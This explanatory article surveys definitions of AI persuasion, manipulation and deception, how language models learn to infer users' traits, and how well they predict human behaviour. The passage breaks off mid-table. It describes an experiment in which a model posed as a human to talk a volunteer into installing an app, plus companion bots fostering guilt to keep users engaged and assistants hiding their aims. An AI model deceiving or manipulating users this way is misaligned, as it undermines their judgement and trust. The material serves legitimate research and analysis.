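# AI systems that predict and manipulate human behaviour, and the risks of models that converse like humans

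## What prediction, persuasion, manipulation and deception mean

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train them to predict text, most of it written by people, and from this they learn a good deal about what people believe, want and do. People then talk to these programs for advice, company and help with decisions, so the same program can both predict human behaviour and influence it. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers all study the consequences, but they use the central terms differently, and some call persuasion what others call manipulation.

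A simple case shows most of the differences. A woman gets to know a stranger by text message, but he is invented, and a language model writes everything he sends. He says he is 31 and works as a freelance software engineer in Mumbai. For a week he asks about her day, returns to things she mentioned earlier, makes occasional typos and goes offline at night. On the seventh day he recommends a productivity app and asks her to install it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that staged this with volunteers and a harmless app. Its purpose was to test whether software could take over the work of romance-baiting, a fraud that builds affection or friendship over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment.

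### What happens in the week of messages

A language model is a program trained to assign probabilities to the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of one. After "How was your", the token "day" gets a high probability and "giraffe" a very low one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The same ability can extend to predicting how the person it is talking to will probably answer, or whether she is likely to install an app. Such a prediction doesn't affect her unless someone acts on it.

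The training has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. The resulting model can continue almost any document fluently but, as Gressel and colleagues note, makes a poor conversation partner. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions and keep up a persona, often by being rewarded for answers that people or other models rate well. Either stage could teach a model to manipulate. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that novels and internet text contain plenty of manipulation for a model to copy, and that rewarding a model for approval encourages any behaviour that wins it, including manipulation.

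In the text messages the model also imitates a person. It would otherwise have replied instantly in long, flawless paragraphs, so the experimenters added software that split its replies into short messages, put in small typos and simulated typing delays. Imitation doesn't always fool people. For example, a child who asks for a bedtime story in a pirate's voice knows the voice is an imitation. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, by lies or by misleading truths. The imitation in the text messages was deception because the woman believed that a man was writing to her.

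The stranger then makes his request. If he had only explained what the app does and why it might help with the late evenings she complained about, he would have been persuading her, which means changing a belief or action by giving reasons the person can inspect and reject. But he spent the week paying attention to her so that, by the seventh day, she would feel she was answering a friend. Friends are awkward to refuse, so she hardly considers whether the app is any good. As a first definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement in this way. The whole operation is social engineering, which means getting people to hand over money, access or information by exploiting their trust. That term describes the operator's goal, and it also covers cruder methods, such as a single lie to a help desk.

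### What philosophers mean by manipulation

There is little quarrel about persuasion in this narrow sense. Manipulation is another matter, and philosophers have several rival accounts of it.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. This definition fits the text messages and much of what happens online. It also explains what is wrong with manipulation, since people cannot consent to or resist an influence they cannot see. But a good deal of everyday manipulation happens in the open. Robert Noggle gives the example of a teenager nagging for a new phone in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). The parent sees both the influence and the aim behind it. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just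 as visible.

Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that such cases are persuasion or coercion instead. Carroll and colleagues argue along these lines that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they go along with it and coerced if they do not assent. But this makes the nagging teenager a coercer, which stretches the word far beyond its usual meaning.

Noggle sorts the accounts into three rough families, with hidden influence as a member of the first.

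Accounts in the first family define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Taken strictly, this definition covers little besides subliminal advertising as people usually (and probably wrongly) imagine it, where a flashed message makes the viewer buy a drink without thinking. It excludes guilt trips, because the person being guilt-tripped still deliberates, often at length. If "bypassing reason" instead means any non-rational influence, the definition includes graphic warnings about smoking and wearing a good suit to a job interview, which few people would call manipulative.

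On the second view, manipulation is trickery. Trickery includes deception, which leads someone into a false belief, but also leading them to feel an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or to focus on the wrong thing. Shakespeare's Iago does all three to Othello. Supporters of this view disagree over whether to judge a belief or emotion faulty by what the manipulator thinks or by an objective standard. The choice matters a great deal for a machine, which may have no opinion about whether the belief or emotion is faulty.

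The third family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes the drug to avoid upsetting him. The pressure account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, which the trickery account does not, but most of its proponents present pressure as only one form of manipulation.

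In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow combined the last two ideas, defining manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers far more of the clear cases than either half alone, but it leaves open what the two halves have in common. Some philosophers, including Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any list of conditions will ever capture the concept.

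### Definitions written for AI systems

Philosophers usually have a human manipulator in mind. Carroll and colleagues asked what would count as manipulation by a system whose designers never wanted it to manipulate anyone. They identified four features of manipulation, each of which has problems.

The first mark of manipulation is incentive. A system has an incentive to change a person if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. In a diagram, this incentive exists if arrows lead from the system's decisions to the user's state of mind, and from there to the reward. A system with too little data or training may never act on its incentive. In principle, a system with random settings could also behave manipulatively without any incentive.

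Intent, the second, is meant to separate accidents from reliable patterns. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, not whether it is conscious. One proposal they discuss counts an action as intended if the system performed it, had alternatives, and rated none of them higher by its own model of the world and its own goals. For a language model, nobody can directly observe either the model of the world or the goals.

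Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is less clear what they have to be unaware of, which could be that an AI system is running at all, how it was trained, or how it picks its outputs. Asking people whether they are aware doesn't help much, because the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

The remaining criterion is harm. By one definition, an action harms you if you would have been better off without it, so applying the definition requires a description of what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed, the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed, or no feed. Each choice assumes a view about which changes in people are bad. Calling all deliberate influence manipulation, whether or not it does harm, does not work either, because that would include a program that teaches mathematics, which is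 meant to change what its students believe.

Carroll and colleagues do not combine the marks into one definition, but a group led by Google DeepMind did adopt one. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for rational persuasion and manipulation. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

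Both definitions are based on likely effect and don't mention intent or whether the influence is hidden, which makes them much easier to apply to a transcript. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. In their example, a fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Rational persuasion can also lead to harm, as when someone follows excellent advice about nutritious meals and serves a child one that triggers an allergy nobody mentioned.

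*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 people, tightens this definition by adding that rational persuasion requires transparent goals. It also separates harm in the process, which every manipulative attempt causes by undermining a person's reasoning, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt works and leaves the person worse off.

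*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) goes furthest in defining manipulation and deception by their effects. Under its definitions, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and deceptive if it leads them away from the beliefs they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. By contrast, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) returns to hiddenness, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective the user does not know about.

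### Four hard cases

These definitions classify the fake engineer from Mumbai the same way but differ on less obvious examples. The table applies four of the definitions to four cases.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Four marks | DeepMind's 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rail company's assistant tells a nervous traveller about real plane crashes | Manipulation, if she cannot easily notice the selection | Manipulation: her fear outruns the risk | Covert; the other three need evidence | Manipulation: true facts misrepresent the danger |
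| A feed puts enraging posts first because people click on them | Hidden, but not manipulation if somebody has to intend it | Manipulation only by an objective standard of what is faulty | Incentive and covertness; doubtful intent, disputed harm | Manipulation in substance, though written for generative AI |
| A companion chatbot greets a returning user with "I missed you" | Manipulation, if it serves to keep her there and she does not know | Manipulation, if she feels guilt or tenderness that nothing warrants | Depends on whether longer chats earned reward in training | Manipulation, if it is likely to distort her choices |
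| An assistant argues a user out of a false belief about vaccines and conceals that this was its task | Manipulation | Not manipulation, as far as the belief goes | Covert, probably intended, hardly harmful | Rational persuasion |

If manipulation is defined strictly, as influence that bypasses a person's reason entirely, none of the four cases would count, because in each the person still reads, weighs options and chooses. That seems a good reason to set the strict definition aside.

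The plane crash example is adapted from Carroll and colleagues, who use it to show that manipulation can rely on the truth. Every statement in it is true, but it misleads by leaving out the millions of flights that landed safely, and vivid accidents come to mind more easily than statistics. It also counts as manipulation under Tarsney's test, if we assume, reasonably, that a better-informed traveller would be less afraid. Any safeguard that checks only for false statements will miss this kind of manipulation.

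A social media feed can influence people even when no one intends to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think it plausible that recommender systems have learned to favour angry and sensational posts, and note that platforms have had to add explicit rules to demote such posts. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, concludes that "manipulation" is the wrong word for much of this influence, because the standard accounts of manipulation presuppose an intention or attitude that one often cannot find in algorithmic curation. The philosopher Michael Klenk instead proposes a different account. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that his account focuses on the function an influence serves, and that a website's design can have a function no individual intended.

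A chatbot's greeting "I missed you" is false if, as Gressel and colleagues write, language models have no genuine emotions. Many users will take it as a pleasantry and come to no harm, but others will take it seriously. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (Blog of the APA, 2025) discusses the deception that comes from believing such systems to be friends or therapists. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) has a category for output that steers users toward prolonged or repeated interaction, and the greeting can belong there whether or not anyone believes it. The pressure account, which does not cover the other cases, applies once the greeting turns into a plea not to leave. Classifying the greeting therefore requires knowing how the user understands it and what the company gains when she stays.

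The definitions disagree most about the vaccine case. Evidence made her belief more accurate, so the case passes the tests set by El-Sayed and colleagues and by Tarsney. Under the definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, she was still manipulated, because she did not know where the conversation was heading. Even DeepMind's two papers differ. Under the 2026 wording, the argument no longer counts as rational persuasion because its goal was not transparent. The concealment matters even when the cause is good, because the same hidden instruction would work just as well for a bad cause, and the user cannot tell which one she is getting.

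### Does manipulation need intent?

In ordinary speech, manipulation implies intent, and there are arguments for keeping intent in the definition. A definition without it can include behaviour that seems accidental. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that tries random behaviour during training and once, by chance, does something covert and harmful that its reward happens to favour. Intent also makes a moral difference. Noggle's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man on a subway train so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, who deliberately shoves a rival for a job out of the closing doors. The unavoidable bumping does not excuse the shove. Similarly, every website has to put something at the top of the page, but it still matters whether someone chose that item to exploit the reader.

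Human manipulators, including small children, often lack the intention that the theory requires. Marcia Baron argues that wanting to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who makes her neglectful relatives feel guilty by showering them with extravagant gifts. In Manne's view, Joan is manipulating them without consciously planning to.

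For AI, a rule that requires intent would also be nearly unenforceable, because there is no agreed method for measuring intent in a language model. A company could escape the rule by not looking too closely at what its training rewards. Financial regulators have worked both with and without such a requirement. Market manipulation must be intentional in the United States, but not in the United Kingdom.

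The case against requiring conscious intent is stronger, at least where the purpose is to protect people rather than assign blame. Accidental influence should still not count as manipulation. But influence should count if a system's training, its instructions or the business around it reliably favour bypassing people's judgement. Whoever built or deployed the system is then responsible.

From here on, manipulation means influence that bypasses a person's judgement, typically by hiding aims, deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness. This is close to Rudinow's definition, whose two halves both involve bypassing judgement. Manipulation doesn't require a false statement or a bad outcome. Persuasion still means only giving reasons that a person can inspect and reject, even where DeepMind's researchers use the word more broadly.

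The philosopher Alan Strudler describes manipulation as working only because the person is unaware of how it works. This suggests a rough test, which is whether the influence would last if the person knew how it worked. If the rail company's assistant had added that it picked these accidents to sell train tickets, most of its influence would have vanished. If the other assistant had disclosed its task and the user had still found the evidence good after checking it, then the argument persuaded her, and the deception about the assistant's neutrality is a separate matter. If she was convinced only because she thought the assistant was neutral, she was manipulated into a true belief. The test doesn't help with guilt trips and pleas to stay, which can work even on people who understand exactly how they work. In those cases, the question is whether the influence exploits a weakness.

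Researchers can seldom apply such a test in experiments. They mostly measure how far people's beliefs or actions shift, and a ten-point shift looks the same whatever caused it. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call the effect they measured "persuasive efficacy", even though they set out to study manipulation.

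## Why learning to predict text also teaches a model about people

A language model can play a freelance software engineer for a week without being taught psychology. It learns most of what it needs in pre-training, where its only task is to predict the next token, because predicting what people write often depends on working out what they think and feel.

### The training objective

At each position in the training text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and a formula scores the probability it gave to the token that actually came. The score, known as the loss, is the average over all positions of

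−log p(next token | preceding text)

where the vertical bar means "given". A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost rises without limit as the probability approaches 0. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have lowered the loss.

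Suppose a customer writes, "You have moved my delivery for the third time. I am absolutely", and the next word is "furious". A model that doesn't detect her anger spreads probability across "sure", "certain" and "delighted", and gives "furious" a probability of 0.05. Its loss on that word is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats. A model that infers the anger gives "furious" a probability of 0.40, and its loss is 0.92 nats. Training therefore favours the second model, even though nobody has labelled the message as angry.

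The two probabilities could arise as follows. Say that angry customers write "furious" at this point 49% of the time and other customers 4% of the time. A model that thinks anger 80% likely should give the word 0.8 × 0.49 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.40. A model that ignores the complaint and assumes that 2% of customers are angry, as in messages generally, arrives at about 0.05. In general,

p(next token | text) = Σ p(mood | text) × p(next token | text, mood)

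where the sum runs over the possible moods. The formula also discourages jumping to conclusions, because a model that was certain of the anger would pay heavily whenever the customer turned out to be joking.

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied the same kind of prediction in people. He asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting spaces as letters. The person guessed 89 of 129 correctly and made most mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways. In another test, the guesser kept trying until each letter was right, and needed only one attempt for 79 of 102. Guesses improved with more context. With no preceding letters, the best guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 letters known,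 and 80% with 100.

Shannon measured what remains unpredictable as the average uncertainty about the next letter j once the preceding block of letters b is known:

F = −Σ p(b, j) log₂ p(j | b)

This is the loss of an ideal predictor, measured in bits instead of nats. If all 26 letters were equally likely, it would be 4.7 bits per letter. Shannon estimated it at roughly one bit per letter for ordinary literary English, given up to 100 letters of context.

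The guessers relied on what they knew of words, idioms, clichés and grammar. Shannon didn't test whether knowing something about the author would also have helped them. He pointed out that a list of the best guesses for every possible string of preceding letters could replace the guesser. Such a list would predict well without representing anyone's mood.

### From predicting text to representing its authors

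The argument that language models nevertheless learn about authors runs like this:

1. People with beliefs, aims and moods produce the text.
2. The best predictions of the text make use of those hidden causes.
3. Training moves models towards better predictions.
4. So models come to represent the hidden causes.

The first premise is mostly true. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate, which then leads to words. Exceptions include server logs and other automatically generated text. Authors may also feign the state of mind that best explains their text. For example, an advertisement praising a mattress is better evidence that the copywriter wants to sell it than that the copywriter sleeps well on it.

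The lookup list matters for the second premise. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible strings of 100 characters, so almost every long passage is new and would not be on the list. The model needs knowledge that also applies to passages it has never seen. Knowing a writer's mood can help it predict new passages, but so can knowing which words tend to occur together, and this simpler knowledge could provide much of the same benefit.

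A model could also predict text from population averages, without working out who is writing. This works after "Happy New", because almost everybody writes "Year" next. Averages fail when people differ and the text so far reveals which sort of person is writing. Andreas built a miniature encyclopedia to show this. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, A, some believed another set, B, and the rest believed everything in both. Each article contained ten statements by a single writer, without a label. Suppose the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. After five statements from A, the writer is 97% likely to believe only A, and the chance that the next statement comes from B is about 1.5%. Averaged over all writers, that chance would be 50%.

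Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the model's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, 89% of what the model generated was A-type. Because the authors in the training data contradicted one another, the model as a whole gave no consistent account of the world they described, but it could write like any of them.

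The third premise needs more care, because training finds improvements but not necessarily the best ones, and a trait that rarely changes the next word may never be worth learning. In 2022, Andreas gave GPT-3 the sentence "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", and the model contradicted it by describing the mother making grilled cheese for the narrator as a child. Current models seldom make mistakes this crude. But we can still infer from the objective only what would help a model, so we have to examine a particular model to find out what it has learned.

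Andreas collected some early evidence of this kind. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it any star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and predicted the ratings with 92% accuracy. Setting that unit to a high or low value made the model write favourable or hostile reviews, respectively. In another experiment, a model answered questions that people on the internet often get wrong. About 38% of its answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, compared with 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and under 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no information about the facts in question, so the model must have been adjusting to the kind of author they implied.

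### What researchers have found inside recent models

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the user's age, from the numbers inside the model as it processes text. If the probe succeeds, those numbers contain the information, but the information may also be plain in the text itself, and the model may not use it.

Both problems affect the evidence on user traits. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues reported probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from an open model, Llama-2-Chat, with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, and it scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the trait, so a model of the user could add almost nothing to the accuracy. Garg notes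 that this doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks such a model.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. The same patterns appeared in response to users who never named a feeling. For example, a message from someone with no savings and an eviction notice activated the "desperate" pattern. But Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, showed that a much simpler method can also detect unnamed emotions. He represented each story as the average of fixed word vectors, which are lists of numbers that record only which words tend to appear near which others. For twelve emotions, in stories that avoided naming them, this method ranked a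 story with the right emotion above one with another emotion 84% to 88% of the time.

Barenholtz used stories generated by another model because the originals were not available, and he points out that his results don't apply to experiments that intervene in a model. One test by Sofroniew and colleagues is also hard to explain by word associations alone. They told the model about taking Tylenol for back pain, and when they changed only the dose, the model's emotion patterns changed too. They also found that strengthening a pattern changed the model's output, which would not happen if the pattern were only a by-product of the wording.

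Sofroniew and colleagues found that the patterns follow whichever emotion matters for the next words, rather than tracking one person's feelings continuously. The model can still look back through the conversation to recover earlier emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) highlights their finding that the model also has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. A conversational model needs some such separation to answer a distressed user calmly.

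The best recent evidence on what models infer about users comes from Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. They asked three small open models multiple-choice questions about the users in real chats and treated the probabilities of the answers as the model's beliefs about each user. They then learned a compressed code for these beliefs that they could read and overwrite. In Llama-3.1-8B, overwriting the code changed 78% of the answers to the intended value, such as from male to female. A random change of the same size flipped 13%. Overwriting a user's inferred income could also make the model suggest cheaper travel.

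The method is imprecise, because changing one trait also shifted the answers about other traits 37% of the time. The researchers may also have trained a new way to change the answers that the model doesn't normally use. And the experiment measured what a model infers about its users, which may be false. Still, it was a better test than earlier ones that planted clues in the prompt. Probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on planted clues were nearly perfect on similar prompts but scored only about 0.4 out of 1 on natural conversations.

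Some of what models infer is little more than stereotype. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced how a model gets from a user's liking for heavy weights to "male" in a biographical form, which applies a population average to one person. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) found that a model grouped written profiles of users by their wording rather than by the genres the users reviewed most. A probe for the favourite genre was right 45% of the time, while always naming the most common genre would have been right 53% of the time.

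A model can also detect a trait in a user without acting on it. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe could partly recover the gender of the name at the end of a message, but changing the name did not affect the model's answers. Writing style associated with gender was much easier to recover from the model, and it did affect the answers.

So the argument's conclusion holds in a modest form. Language models pick up a good deal about the people in a text, and some of this information affects the models' output. The evidence doesn't show that models form a unified or accurate picture of a particular user.

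### Simulators and predictors

People also disagree about what kind of thing this training produces. One view, which spread among AI safety writers in 2022, is that a language model is a simulator. On this view, the trained network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like the objects that move according to those laws. Just as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the animals they govern, a model can write a smuggler's plan and then the customs officer who ruins it without necessarily sharing either character's goals.

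*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) rejects the common description of models as merely imitating people, and argues that predicting someone is harder than being that person. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which one a stranger is about to make up would take extraordinary insight. Similarly, an actress who knows a man well enough can play him making his usual mistakes without being prone to them herself. Much of the text on the internet also took hours to write or reports experimental results, and the model has to predict it immediately.

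Both views hold that a text predictor is not limited to human ability, but they differ over where the difficulty lies. The simulator view emphasises a general ability to continue any scene, with the prompt supplying the character. Yudkowsky guesses that working out exactly who is speaking is harder, and expects a system that has learned to do this to think quite differently from a human. Andreas is closer to the simulator view, since he assigns beliefs to the authors a model imitates and not to the model as a whole. But he claims less than either, and says the experiments he reviewed found only "narrow slices" of belief and intention, useful for specific tasks.

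Some readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that it proves something about the training task and then draws a conclusion about the trained system. They have a point, because a hard task leaves room for a system to become very capable but doesn't show how capable any system has become or how it works inside. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, that training to predict text doesn't guarantee a system will stop at human competence. That claim seems right. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a theory in neuroscience that brains also learn by predicting their next sensory input, and build a model of the world in the process.

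If models are simulators, anyone who writes the right prompt can get one to play a manipulative character. If Yudkowsky is right, the system playing that character may understand the person it is talking to better than any human manipulator could.

### What markets have to do with language

Prediction in financial markets also depends on what people think. In 1936, the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice, so a sensible entrant ignores her own taste and tries to predict what the others will choose, knowing that they are doing the same. A share price likewise depends on what traders believe about a company and on what they expect other traders to believe.

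People express many of these beliefs in words, such as in earnings calls, news reports, central bank statements and online forums. Suppose a central bank has described itself as "patient" about inflation for months and now writes "vigilant". Bond prices may fall within seconds, even though the bank has not changed interest rates. A system that predicts prices does better if it can read the statement. To read it well, the system has to infer what the bank intends and how other readers will take it, which is the same kind of inference as recognising an angry customer.

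Yudkowsky points out that the text models learn to predict includes news stories about what happened on a particular day. When a story has spent several paragraphs on rising prices and continues with "The central bank on Thursday", a model that has learned how central banks behave will give "raised" a higher probability. A model trained only on text therefore acquires knowledge that is useful for forecasting, although nobody set out to build a forecaster. But if the training text includes other articles about the same decision, the model can lower its loss by remembering the outcome, so only events from after the training data was collected can show how well it forecasts.

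A predictor given only past prices could learn that volatile days come in clusters, that airline shares tend to fall when oil prices rise, and that prices often become more volatile at the hours when governments publish statistics. Its data would not include the causes of these patterns. A factory fire and a fraud investigation might cause the same 4% drop on the first day and very different prices a month later, and the predictor could not distinguish them until the prices diverged. It would also miss any news that traders had not yet acted on.

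A model trained only to predict market prices would not learn English. One could argue that it would have to, because people's reading and talking affect prices and a perfect predictor would have to model the causes, but prices carry far too little information for this. Thousands of different articles could lie behind the same 4% drop, and no amount of training can recover differences that leave no trace in the data. Garg calls this weak identification, meaning that a hidden cause matters but the evidence barely reveals it. The model might develop an internal state that works roughly like "bad news" or "panic". If its designers added news reports to its input, training could teach it to read, but only as far as reading helped it predict prices. It might learn which words alarm bond traders and still be unable to hold a conversation.

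### Knowing what people will do is not wanting to change it

Pre-training does not reward a model for influencing anyone, because the text it predicts has already been written. The customer wrote "furious" long before the model was trained on her message, and nothing the model outputs can calm her down or make her easier to predict. The model can lower its loss only by predicting better.

Learning about human motives is also different from having them. *If AIs are trained on human data…*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a model learns facts about words such as "love" and "kindness" because these help it predict text, and that this does not make it pursue love or kindness in the sense people mean. The page is responding to the hope that human text will make AI systems benevolent, but its argument applies equally to bad motives, since a model, like a novelist, can learn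 how a swindler talks without wanting to swindle anyone.

A model's aims must come from something other than text prediction, such as its operator's instructions or the rewards it receives in post-training. Whatever the aim is, knowledge of people makes it easier to achieve. In the romance-baiting experiment, the experimenters gave the model the goal of getting the app installed, and pre-training had already taught it most of what it needed to sound like a friend.

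## How accurately AI predicts people, events and markets

A model's knowledge of people could help it predict what most people do, what one particular person will do, or what many people will bring about together, such as an election result or a share price. These are different tasks. A shop that knows 70% of its customers accept the default delivery option can plan its vans without knowing what each customer will choose. The operator of a romance-baiting fraud needs to predict whether a particular woman will install an app. Language models are now good at some of these predictions and much worse at others.

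### What people do on average

The broadest attempt to predict human choices is Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which means they trained it further on a smaller, specialised data set. This data set, Psych-101, describes 160 psychology experiments in text and records, trial by trial, the more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in them.

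Centaur predicted the choices of participants whose data was kept out of its training more accurately than existing cognitive models, which psychologists design to explain how people do particular tasks. Its predictions also remained accurate when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in kinds of experiment that were missing from the training data.

Centaur made these predictions one choice at a time, using the participant's earlier choices as input, which can make a predictor look better than it is. Suppose someone plays two slot machines. For 50 rounds the left machine pays out 80% of the time and the right one 20%, and then the odds swap without warning. Most people notice and switch machines a few rounds later. A rule that always predicts the same choice as last time will get nearly every choice right and miss only the switch. But if the rule played the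 game itself, it would stay with the left machine indefinitely.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur both at predicting choices and at playing the tasks itself. In the slot machine task, it predicted choices better than the original Llama model but adapted less well when it played, and in some runs it never changed machines. (The choices it predicted came from a simple simulated learner, not people, which weakens this comparison a little.) In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a model designed for the task, but its own play didn't show this pattern. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, a specialised model was better at both predicting and playing. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace volunteers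 with simulated participants, because a simulated participant has to make its own choices without any human choices to follow.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that two systems can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms, so matching people's choices doesn't show that a model thinks as they do. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition and could be fitted to behaviour unrelated to cognition. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the psychologist and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a person's. Binz agreed in The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind.

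Centaur can still help researchers find explanations. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another AI model suggested that people were counting the positive ratings and, if there was a tie, following the most reliable expert. Binz's team looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule did not. In all of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the team replaced the rule with a weighted average, the resulting model was as accurate as Centaur and simple enough to understand.

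Social scientists often need a coarser prediction, such as which of two messages will make people more willing to donate. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reviews large studies of such predictions. Language models could reproduce some experimental findings and often the direction of an effect, but they could get its size wrong. They had more trouble with interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message persuades younger people but annoys older people.

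Models' estimates of average answers are useful but rough. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a model answered new questions on behalf of 1,784 real people. Its average answer to a question typically differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. A survey of ten people would be about as far off.

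### What a particular person will do

The model in that study was producing digital twins. A digital twin is a model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Early results were encouraging. The Twin-2K-500 project collected answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 Americans, and its twins predicted withheld answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%. When the participants answered the same questions again, they matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%, so the twins' accuracy was about 88% of the participants' own. Another group built twins from two-hour interviews and reported a similar ratio, 85%, for a well-known national survey.

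Peng and colleagues ran 19 new preregistered studies of digital twins from the Twin-2K-500 project, in which a model predicts a person's responses from hundreds of their earlier answers about their personality, abilities and preferences. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or apply for a job. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. The same model scored 74.6% when given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 73.4% when given no information about them, while random answers scored 62.9%. The hundreds of earlier answers therefore added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with demographic facts alone.

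The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell exactly in step with people's, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts alone and 0.08 using no personal information. Peng and colleagues note that a correlation of 0.20 is about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

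A small example shows how predictions can be highly accurate with so little insight. Five colleagues rate working from home on a scale from 1 to 7. As in the study, accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scale's width, which is 6.

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Ema | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 93% | None |
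| Every prediction one point too low | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 83% | 1 |

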